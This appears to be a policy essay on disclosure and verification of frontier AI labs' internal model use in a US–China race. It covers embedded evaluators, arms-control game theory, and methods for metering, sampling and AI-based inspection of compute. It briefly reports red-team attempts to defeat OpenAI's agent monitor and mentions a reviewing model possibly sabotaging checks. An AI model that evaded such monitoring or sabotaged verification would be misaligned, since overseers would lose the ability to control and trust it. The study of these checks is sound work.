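Companies have begun to invite outside evaluators to work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,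 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR is less independent than a bank examiner, who works for the government and can't be sent away by the bank. METR assesses companies at their invitation, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to them. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's Anthropic team during talks, and that the person had declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

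People with inside access can run tests that readers of published figures can't. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found weaknesses in it as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring in the same way. Such attacks show how much a monitor misses, which Anthropic's published blocking rate doesn't.

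Chinese officials may see METR as part of the Western system. It belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency and to a California cybersecurity task force, and it helps the British and European AI offices. But it has also published findings that embarrassed its hosts, which is some evidence that it doesn't just repeat what they tell it. That record would matter if Chinese officials had to decide whether to believe a METR report that an American company had slowed down.

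METR's agreement to examine one company also doesn't let it examine others, and the assessors at OpenAI can look only at what their agreed scope covers. A company with something to hide could decline to invite any assessors.

### What else could they report?

Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. The first group of indicators would help them judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. It includes how a company divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running agents. Economists need these figures to find out whether extra automated researchers can make up for scarce chips, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of them.

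A second group of measures would help detect an explosion that had begun, using the fraction of research contributions made by AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Neither measure is enough alone, but if both rose together for several quarters, automation would be the likely cause.

The third group concerns control. Companies would report how they decide to give an internal system more access, where they use such systems in important research decisions, how people oversee the systems, and what incidents have occurred.

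OpenAI's November report covers spending on agents relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers divide their time, and its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because OpenAI counts hours, dollars and completed tasks, while Anthropic has a model rate categories of work. If an American company and a Chinese one each chose its own measures, neither government would learn much about who was moving faster. Agreeing on common definitions might help more than publishing additional figures.

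*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information companies could disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. It covers both public documents and the confidential reports that companies owe under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code. The confidential reports make redaction less of a problem at home, because regulators can read what companies withhold from competitors, but a rival state sees only the public documents unless it negotiates for more.

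The table lists the main items and how far a rival state could rely on each today.

| Item | Who sees it now | Could a rival state rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by Claude | The public | As a rough trend only, because Claude made the ratings |
| OpenAI's agent hours and completion rates | The public | As a rough trend only, because OpenAI chose the tasks and the method |
| Speed of progress at Anthropic | METR saw internal scores; the public has its estimate | Partly, if it trusts METR and accepts a range of 1.3 to 3 |
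| Algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts | Anthropic and METR | No, it can't see them |
| Split of compute between safety and capabilities | The public has one week of figures from Anthropic | No, because METR's planned check didn't go ahead |
| Anthropic's statement that it met its threshold | The public | Partly, but the company decides what it "expects" |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The public has OpenAI's account | Not without access to its records |
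| Quarterly risk summaries in California and New York | State regulators | No, they are confidential and nobody verifies them |
| Detailed EU reports on a model | EU regulators, once the model is on the market | No, and they may not exist for models kept inside |
| Weaknesses in the monitoring of agents | The company and its assessors; the public has redacted reports | Partly, for the systems tested and the date of the test |
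| Research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai | The public, through stock-market filings | For total spending, but not for what agents do |

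## Would disclosure calm a rival or alarm it?

Accurate figures on how American companies use their own models could alarm China as easily as reassure it. Chinese officials might learn that people still direct the research, but also that the American lead is bigger than they thought, or where an attack would do the most damage.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another could respond by arming too or by attacking. An agreement not to arm needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. But monitoring also reveals other secrets, and a state that learns too many of them gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. The two states can agree only if $\tau_{min} \le \tau_{max}$, where $\tau_{min}$ is the least monitoring that deters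 cheating and $\tau_{max}$ is the most that is safe for the inspected state.

After the 1991 Gulf War, no level of monitoring could prove that Iraq's weapons were gone without also revealing how to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring him down. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had none when the United States invaded in 2003.

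Coe and Vaynman also found that if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, the two states can always agree, however tempting it is to cheat. In that case, the huge prize at the end of an intelligence explosion would not by itself rule out an agreement. However, their model assumes that a cheater gains only a little between observations. In the example of a leader eight months ahead, that assumption holds early on but fails near the end, when the leader's gap over a follower progressing at today's pace grows by eleven months in just two months.

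### What the leader would give away

The most obvious loss from disclosure is the secrecy of a company's research methods, which was the reason for most of the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. Sharing those methods might reassure a rival because it would shrink the lead the rival fears, but few companies would agree to provide reassurance that way.

Security weaknesses are harder to separate from the evidence a rival needs. To show that people supervise its agents, a company would have to explain how its monitoring works and which systems it covers. Inspectors who traced a model through those systems might also learn where the company keeps its backup copies. That information could help an attacker stop engineers from recovering from sabotage by restoring an earlier copy.

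Revealing the size of a lead is awkward whether the lead is large or small. A large lead frightens the follower, while a small one encourages it to try harder and weakens the leader's position in negotiations. Britain had a similar problem in the early 1930s, when it opposed inspections of its armed forces. Ministers feared that inspections would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the navy put it, and show France that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. An American government that relies on its lead in AI to impress allies might be just as reluctant to reveal that the lead is small.

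According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is milder in countries with a free press and at privately run sites, because inspectors find fewer unrelated secrets there. American AI laboratories fit that description fairly well, unless their chips also serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A Chinese laboratory would probably have more to lose from the same inspection.

### Promises and costly signals

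A company could avoid these losses by publishing only a promise that people will stay in charge of its research. But a company planning to hand the research over to AI would probably publish the same promise, so it would do little to reassure a rival. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American project is dangerous. If 95% of harmless projects and 90% of dangerous ones would make the promise, hearing it should lower China's estimate only to 9.5%.

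Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can build trust with costly signals, steps that a trustworthy state will take but an untrustworthy one finds too expensive or risky. This works if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. He would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe.

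An AI company could send a credible signal of restraint by moving a large share of its chips from research to serving customers for six months, provided a rival could verify the move. A state preparing a bid for dominance would be reluctant to allow this, because it would lose research time when it most needed it. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August would have been a weak signal, because the company gave most of the freed chips to other models.

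A leader can also give up too much to send a signal. If it gives up six months of an eight-month lead and the rival doesn't respond in kind, it has only two months left. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction of effects. That is encouraging, although the participants weren't risking their country's independence.

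Friendly words can sometimes reassure a rival without a sacrifice to back them up. *Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that a hostile state takes on a burden when it acts cooperative while making its real plans in secret. If that burden is heavy enough, a consistent friendly line is some evidence of friendly plans. An American company that publicly promised to keep people in charge, while planning the opposite, would have to deceive many of its own researchers, and employees of such companies have already asked for help in slowing automated research. The promise is more credible if staff can see what the company does and are free to talk about it.

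Silence is poor evidence of restraint. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes how a highly determined state may hide its determination, because showing it would make the other side prepare for conflict. By the same reasoning, a government planning to surprise its rival wouldn't volunteer that its research had doubled in speed. Publishing such a figure may make the rival more worried about what the leading state can do but slightly less worried about what it intends.

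### When a report tips the balance

Disclosure matters most when it changes a rival's decision about sabotage, the threat on which MAIM relies. As before, sabotage pays when its expected benefit exceeds its cost, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{sD}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the rival assigns to the leader being close to a decisive advantage, $C$ is the cost of sabotage, $s$ is the chance that sabotage succeeds, and $D$ is the loss that successful sabotage would avert. With invented values of $C=10$, $s=0.5$ and $D=100$, the threshold for $p$ is 0.2.

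A government that puts $p$ at 0.10 therefore holds back. Suppose it then reads that the leader's research has doubled in speed, and suppose such news is three times as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one. The odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so $p$ rises to 0.25 and sabotage becomes worthwhile. Equally strong evidence of safety, perhaps news that a chip shortage is about to end the acceleration, brings $p$ back to 0.10.

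A rival government might act on news of a speedup before it learns about the bottlenecks, so a company that has both pieces of information should release them together. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate that progress had doubled but removed the details about bottlenecks. Those details might have calmed a foreign reader or alarmed one further.

A report's effect also depends on what the rival already believed. Suppose outside reviewers examine a project and reach the right verdict three times in four, whether the project is dangerous or harmless. The table shows how two governments with the same 20% threshold would respond.

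| Belief before the review | Without a review | After a verdict of "dangerous" | After a verdict of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Holds back | 25%, attacks | 4%, holds back |
| 30% | Attacks | 56%, attacks | 13%, holds back |

Without the review, the relaxed government would have left the project alone. With it, there is a 30% chance that this government attacks, and three-quarters of those attacks would hit harmless projects. The suspicious government would have attacked without the review, and there is a 60% chance that the review stops it. Neither government can expect a review to lower its suspicion on average, because a government that expected this should already be less suspicious.

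China may be closer to the relaxed government, if its officials share the scepticism about an intelligence explosion that some researchers reported in 2025. American figures showing rapid acceleration would then be more likely to alarm it than calm it. This argument for withholding the figures weakens as evidence of acceleration becomes public anyway.

For a harmless project with a relaxed rival, the most dangerous evidence is good enough to act on but often wrong. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time would wrongly condemn only 5% of harmless projects, instead of 25%. Reviewers who were right only 60% of the time would be too unreliable to push the relaxed government over its threshold.

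Disclosure can also lower the threshold. If inspectors learn where the backups are and the chance of successful sabotage rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.125. A government that put $p$ at 0.15 would then attack, even though its opinion of the project hadn't changed.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

A rival that learns about the leader's progress may also respond by racing harder and taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how information could make a race more dangerous in this way. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

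If two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster and $\mu$ is 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows neither capability can't tell whether cutting safety would help.

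Governments can't recreate the safest case, since they can hide their progress from a rival but not from themselves. At most, secrecy could reduce the risk in this example from 42% to 33%. But if the teams are half as hostile and $\mu$ is only 0.5, so that success depends mostly on taking risks, secrecy raises the risk from 67% when both capabilities are public to 78% when each team knows only its own.

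The model is a poor fit for two rival states. In it, the side with the higher score always wins, the race ends in one step, and neither side can attack, inspect or negotiate. The results therefore leave out any benefit disclosure has through building trust. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the choice between safety and speed but allowed for luck. In their model, state 1 wins with probability

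$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead matters. As $m$ grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut corners when they discover that they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so public knowledge makes the race safer overall. In one example with high hostility, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At $m=6$, a state with a lead of 0.1, or about 7% of the range of possible capabilities, wins 65% of the time.

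The main reason to want disclosure about AI is the fear that a small lead could become decisive, but revealing capabilities does the most harm when a race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, as frontier models largely are. Unexpected bottlenecks in research would make it less decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases illustrate their model but don't test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about long-range missiles without proving that he had them, and the United States, fearing that it was far behind, built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. That seems doubtful, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public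 proof of Soviet ability, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Under the model, the response to Sputnik was part of a race between close competitors, but a government shocked by a rival's success may react before working out how far behind it is.

The model was designed for states, and an extension covers the case where the loser's work can also cause a disaster, as might happen with two automated research programmes. Both sides then take even less care, because each is responsible for only part of the risk. But the model still leaves out sabotage. It also treats each side's capability as fixed, although publishing research methods would raise the follower's capability.

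Disclosing that work has stopped is different from disclosing how far it has got. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology. While either continues, both risk a disaster that would destroy them. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other did, but it learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Each also suspects that the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops.

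In their numerical example, faster detection first destroys an early stop and later restores it. Each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%. If one unit of time in the model is a year, the results are as follows:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | They may both stop immediately, or both race on |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Neither stops |
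| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and a joint stop is possible again |

If detection takes a long time, a firm that waits for proof that the other has stopped risks disaster for too long, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. If detection is moderately fast, waiting adds little enough risk to be tempting, but if both firms wait, neither ever sees the proof. If detection is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational competitor will soon follow. Even with instant detection, though, the chance that two rational firms would race forever could be as high as about 30%. If each firm thought the other less than about 5% likely to be rational, they would not stop, however fast detection was.

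Jack Clark, in *Import AI 468*, concluded from this paper that a slowdown would require companies to share information and have tools to verify it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has called for a slowdown. The conclusion is reasonable if detection eventually becomes fast enough, but partial improvements could make things worse before then.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. It fits them only loosely, because the firms in the model are identical, stop permanently, agree on the risk and never receive false news of a stop. The two countries are months apart and may disagree about the danger, and either could fake a pause or end a real one overnight. Fudenberg and Koh are still studying what happens when firms can restart. The threat of restarting might support an earlier stop, but it might also prolong the race.

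### What each side should reveal

A state that leads in AI has good reason to keep its methods and security arrangements secret, and often its exact capabilities too. The case for disclosing how it limits its research is much stronger, especially if its rival is already suspicious. Spies, leaks and incidents will reveal some of the work anyway, and a rival that discovers a programme by accident may assume the worst about the rest. Even so, a refusal to answer isn't proof of guilt. Iraq didn't fully answer inspectors' questions before the 2003 invasion, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons were found afterwards.

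The follower's disclosures may do more than the leader's to calm the race. If American officials can't tell whether China is three months behind or eight, they can't slow American research by four months without risking the lead. If China proved that the gap was eight months, the United States could slow down by four and still be ahead. DeepSeek instead chose tests that made its V4 Pro model look closer to the American frontier than the US government's tests did.

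But a follower that proves its weakness takes a risk, since the leader may tighten its controls on chips or use the time to get further ahead, so the follower would want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them. An American government might offer medical or energy research, but sharing general AI methods would help China with the research it had agreed to limit.

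Better monitoring can also reduce how much either side has to reveal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. A comparable instrument for AI would have to measure how much compute research agents use without revealing what they have discovered.

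## Could inspectors verify how a known laboratory uses its models?

Engineers are testing parts of an AI equivalent of the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, but nobody has built a complete one yet. To see what these parts could do, suppose an AI company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and promises to use at most 10% of them to run agents that do AI research. The company cooperates with inspectors, who accept none of its claims without evidence. Data centres it hasn't declared are a separate problem.

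Each month, the company gives the inspectors a ledger of how it used its chips:

| Use | Chips | Kind of work | Who else has a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 30,000 | Inference | The customers |
| Training the next model | 15,000 | Mostly training | Nobody |
| Experiments | 44,000 | Training and inference | Nobody |
| Research agents | 9,000 | Inference | Nobody |
| Idle or under repair | 2,000 | None | Nobody |

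The numbers are invented, though the customers' share resembles that at Anthropic, where serving customers took less than a third of spending on compute in early 2026. Only the chips that run the agents count towards the limit. If the agreement also counted chips running experiments that agents design, the company might soon have to include most of the 44,000.

Internal use is harder to check than customer use because no outsider has a second copy of the records. For the research agents, the company wrote the request, ran the model and received the answer. If inspectors doubt the customer figure, they can ask customers for copies of their requests and bills. Suppose the company listed 30,000 chips as serving customers but secretly used 2,000 of them for its own research. If inspectors picked 44 chip-hours at random from the 30,000 chips and tried to trace each one to a real customer, they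 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one without a customer.

### What a 2% error leaves unexplained

Suppose inspectors can account for the site's work to within 2%. With 100,000 chips on the site, that leaves 2,000 unexplained. The company declared 9,000 chips for its agents, so the true number could be as high as 11,000, which is over the limit of 10,000. The inspectors could confirm compliance only if the company declared 8,000 or fewer.

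Two thousand chips could do a lot of research. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that each chip in a large, fully used cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 2,000 chips produce about 346 billion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that a job of up to eight hours takes 500,000 tokens, so the chips could do the work of about 690,000 researchers. With Chan and colleagues' margin of error, the range is 69,000 to 6.9 million.

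The largest models would probably run more slowly than this, and the estimate depends on agents being as good as human experts. But Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people could do work that advances frontier AI, so even the low figure would be a large addition. The company could also use the chips to run 250 small experiments at once, with eight chips each. Experiments of that size have been enough to develop many important techniques.

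### Counting chips

Inspectors would start by checking the chips in the building against the company's list. This would show how much work the site could do at most, but not what work it had done. The check would also reveal the site's layout and the types of chip, which would be useful to anyone planning to sabotage it.

Counting chips is the simplest check, but it would take more than one visit. At the failure rates Cankaya and colleagues cite from the training of Meta's Llama 3, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 unexpected hardware failures a day. Inspectors would need a way to track faulty chips leaving the building and replacements arriving. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists general techniques for inspecting and continuously monitoring data-centre hardware as still needing research.

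### Metering power and network traffic

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the whole site would draw about 100 megawatts and 2,000 chips would draw about 2 megawatts. A good meter would register a difference of 2 megawatts. But inspectors need to know how much computation the electricity powered, which is harder to determine because the energy a calculation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage.

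Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading would still allow. If the chips have enough spare time for it, the amount is

$$H = \frac{(r_{max}-r_{min})W+\Delta E}{r_h}$$

Here $W$ is the declared work, and $r_{max}$ and $r_{min}$ are the most and least energy each unit of it could have used. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and other overheads, and $r_h$ is the least energy a unit of hidden work could use. Suppose the declared work fills 60% of the site's capacity and could have used between 0.9 and 1.1 units of energy per unit of work, while hidden work uses at least 0.8. Even if the inspectors know the overheads exactly, they can't rule out hidden work equal to 15% of capacity, or 15,000 chips.

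Measurements on A100s, an older type of chip, gave much worse results. The upper bound on hidden work was 116% of capacity, and at least 41% was achievable in practice. The bound can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. Under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors also re-ran the declared work and observed the chips' operating state, the bound fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for the whole site, it would still leave 5,900 chips unexplained, nearly three times as many as a 2% error would.

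A simple meter reveals little about the company's research. More detailed sensors could reveal the design of a model, as researchers have shown by recovering one from a chip's magnetic emissions.

Network traffic provides a second record. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable connecting a site with 100,000 or more chips to the outside world. It would compute a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the company would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would choose fingerprints at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility that checks the data without showing them to the inspectors.

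If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic there was. Each side can watch the device through optical splitters on its cables, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. All this is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

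The design suits customer use better than internal use because it assumes that most traffic serves outside customers. A research agent's output may never leave the building, since the experiment that uses it can run on the next rack. Covering that work would require more taps on the connections between chips, which Cankaya and colleagues are still studying.

### Telling training from inference

Sensors can tell training from inference fairly well on a single chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the power draw of one H200 chip in 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The method separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly by the step that updates the model's parameters. The researchers then disguised training in four ways. In three of the four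 cases, a detector built without examples of that disguise caught at least 99% of the training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on one H200 GPU. The detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples from model training and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within about three seconds.

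The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for alarms that many chips raise together, which might work for a big training run but less well for scattered agents. The method also depends on a reliable reference recording of the declared work. The detector either raised alarms almost constantly or missed hidden training with no sign of a problem when the recording was faulty. The test model had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

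Readings from the chips themselves are easier to collect, but the company's software can alter them. Kimpson cites a classifier based on such readings that reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip but caught only 43% of training disguised by one unfamiliar method. Work on monitoring whole sites is at an earlier stage. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its detector on modelled power draw rather than measurements from a real data centre.

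These tools would help less with internal research than their accuracy suggests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains that one proposed agreement would restrict large training runs and allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. A limit on research agents would restrict one kind of inference. Customers and experiments also use inference, and the three uses together account for 83,000 of the chips in the ledger. The ledger's training line also includes some inference, because reinforcement learning uses it.

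### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check whether the company described its inference accurately by repeating some of it. The company records a request, the model and settings it used, and the answer. A machine that both sides trust then reruns the request with the same model and settings and compares the answers. Small differences are normal because chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the last digits.

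*DiFR* (2025) tests whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. Its simpler version reliably detects a wrong setup from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and works with standard inference software. A more sensitive version, which also compares the model's internal values, can detect some problems from a single token. Rounding may become less of a problem because DeepSeek has published software that makes its V4 model's calculations exactly repeatable.

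Companies have their own reasons to use such checks, which also catch software faults and theft. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a separate server re-checked a model's answers for signs that someone was using them to smuggle the model out. The paper estimates that this would increase the time needed to steal a large model from about a day to more than 200 days, while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of normal output.

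The samples can be small. If 2% of the ledger's records were false, 149 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can only sample work that the company recorded. They would need meters to put an upper limit on how much work went unrecorded, and the best limit so far is the 5.9% measured on A100s.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved problems, including how to develop tests that would make such partial checks hard to fool.

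The machine that re-runs the work must hold a copy of the company's model, one of the company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard, where neither could see the other's data. They list a realistic plan for this centre among their research priorities.

A perfect match proves that a particular model gave a particular answer, but it doesn't show why anyone wanted the answer. The tutoring company's grading program and the training team's would both pass this check.

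### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Inspectors can learn more about the purpose of the work from the agents' instructions, plans and results. A company wouldn't let a rival state's officials read all of these, but it might let an AI model read them if the model reported only whether the company had kept its promise.

In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI model runs in a sealed part of a processor, which hides its contents from everyone outside. The model examines the private data, answers true-or-false questions about them, and signs the result so that the inspectors know it came from the agreed program. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* adds a plan that both sides sign beforehand. Any new question needs new signatures, so neither side can quietly widen the inspection. The paper proposes this for monitoring customers' chats,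 but a treaty could use the same arrangement. One yes-or-no answer a week would reveal at most 52 bits of information a year, about as much as six letters of text.

Parts of such verification already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which programs checked private data from several organisations without revealing them. Harack thinks today's sealed processors are probably secure enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets, because they weren't designed to withstand attacks by a great power. If frontier research could decide the balance of power between two states, its secrets would need the same protection as state secrets.

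An AI inspector also has to be able to judge the research correctly. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a safe result were one to four years away. A small model that fits inside the sealed processor protects the data best but may misjudge complicated research. Using a more capable model on another company's servers would mean trusting that company with some of the data.

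Even a small error rate could change the verdict. Suppose the AI inspector recognises 90% of the agents' work but also mistakes some customer use and experiments, which together take up 74,000 chips, for agent research. If it misjudges 1% of this other work, it counts 8,840 chips and the company passes. If it misjudges 3%, it counts 10,320, and an honest company appears to have broken its promise. The human inspectors could correct for this by including cases with known answers and measuring how often the AI inspector gets them wrong. The company would also need a way to appeal, perhaps by showing the AI inspector more context without revealing it to the human inspectors.

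AI companies already run classifiers on requests to detect forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the forbidden uses, but much harder to prove to outsiders that every request goes through the classifiers. IFP expects a "constant cat-and-mouse game" between AI inspectors and those who try to mislead them.

IFP gives the example that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only when its aim is to make a model safer may be impossible to verify, even in principle. A limit on research agents has a similar problem. The AI inspector can read the company's description of a project's purpose, but the company may have written that description with the inspector in mind.

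### Reviewing the code

Inspectors would have to review the company's code to see whether an agent's program was used to train the next model. This review would provide better evidence of purpose than anything in the ledger.

Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on AI research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and five to chips that inspectors can monitor. For declared organisations, Scher's first choice is to have an AI review all their code and report only possible breaches. This review could also cover experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors could also review large training runs for new methods.

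Scher was considering a ban on certain research, under which a new method in a training run would be evidence of a breach. A limit on agents' compute would not restrict how many new methods the company invents, so the review would have to establish whether people or agents had invented them and how much compute the agents had used. Records of who wrote and approved each change would help, unless approval had become a formality.

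Companies already use AI to check code for bugs and security faults, but adapting these tools for inspectors is harder. Inspectors would have to know that the review covered all the code that ran, and that the reviewing model was capable and wasn't sabotaging the check. Scher suggests keeping a signed record of the company's code for later audit. If the chips or network taps also produced fingerprints of the code that ran, inspectors could check them against the record.

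A leak from this review could do more damage than a leak from a power meter, because the reviewing model would have to read the company's training methods, probably including the kind of detail that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The company could also register its research plans in advance. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental breaches, but it also leaves a dishonest company with fewer excuses. Bypassing registration would itself be an obvious violation, and a company that registered would have to state a project's purpose before it knew what inspectors would ask.

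### Stationing inspectors

Inspectors on site can learn things that a power meter can't measure. They can ask why a project moved from one team to another, and notice if nobody has a good answer. They could also plant faults to test whether the company's reviewers catch them.

Scher cites as a precedent the resident inspectors who have worked full-time at American nuclear plants since 1978. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The compute check that Anthropic dropped would have been a much simpler version of this ledger.

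Stationing inspectors requires little new technology, so states could do it sooner than most of the other checks. Scher also suggests installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices and, where that isn't enough, using secure workplaces without personal devices. At least five employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that the company is complying. This would be cheap, but Scher thinks it wouldn't work against a highly competent adversary.

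Baker and colleagues point out that the reliability of interviews depends on how well people can lie. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should rest mainly on personnel, partly because of security. A human inspector who sees a new training method will remember it, whereas programmers can write an inspection program that keeps only its verdict.

### How the checks fit together

Baker and colleagues group most of these checks into six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and intelligence gathering by states. They argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide a backup if one failed.

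Layers of verification back each other up only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose three checks each catch a breach 60% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time. If all three rely on the same project description from the company, they may all miss it up to 40% of the time. This is a particular danger with internal use, because technical checks can establish which program ran, but inspectors often need the company's documents to learn its purpose. Inspectors can test those documents against interviews and whistleblower reports.

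The layers are also at different stages of development. Some leading chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, already have the sealed areas that an AI inspector needs. But Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed in America, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify a finished leading-edge chip's entire structure without destroying it. New security features would take several years to reach a significant share of the world's AI chips. Devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work, and manufacturers could make them with older technology that both sides can inspect.

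In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. IFP says that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that none of the technologies is mature. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, also describes a small group of engineers. The cost of equipment is another obstacle, since a full rack of the newest chips can cost more than $3 million.

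Two organisations are working on hardware tests of verification. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. All the hardware tests so far are far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. American and Chinese researchers are also working together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November, examines what the two governments could and couldn't verify.

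### A promise that is easier to check

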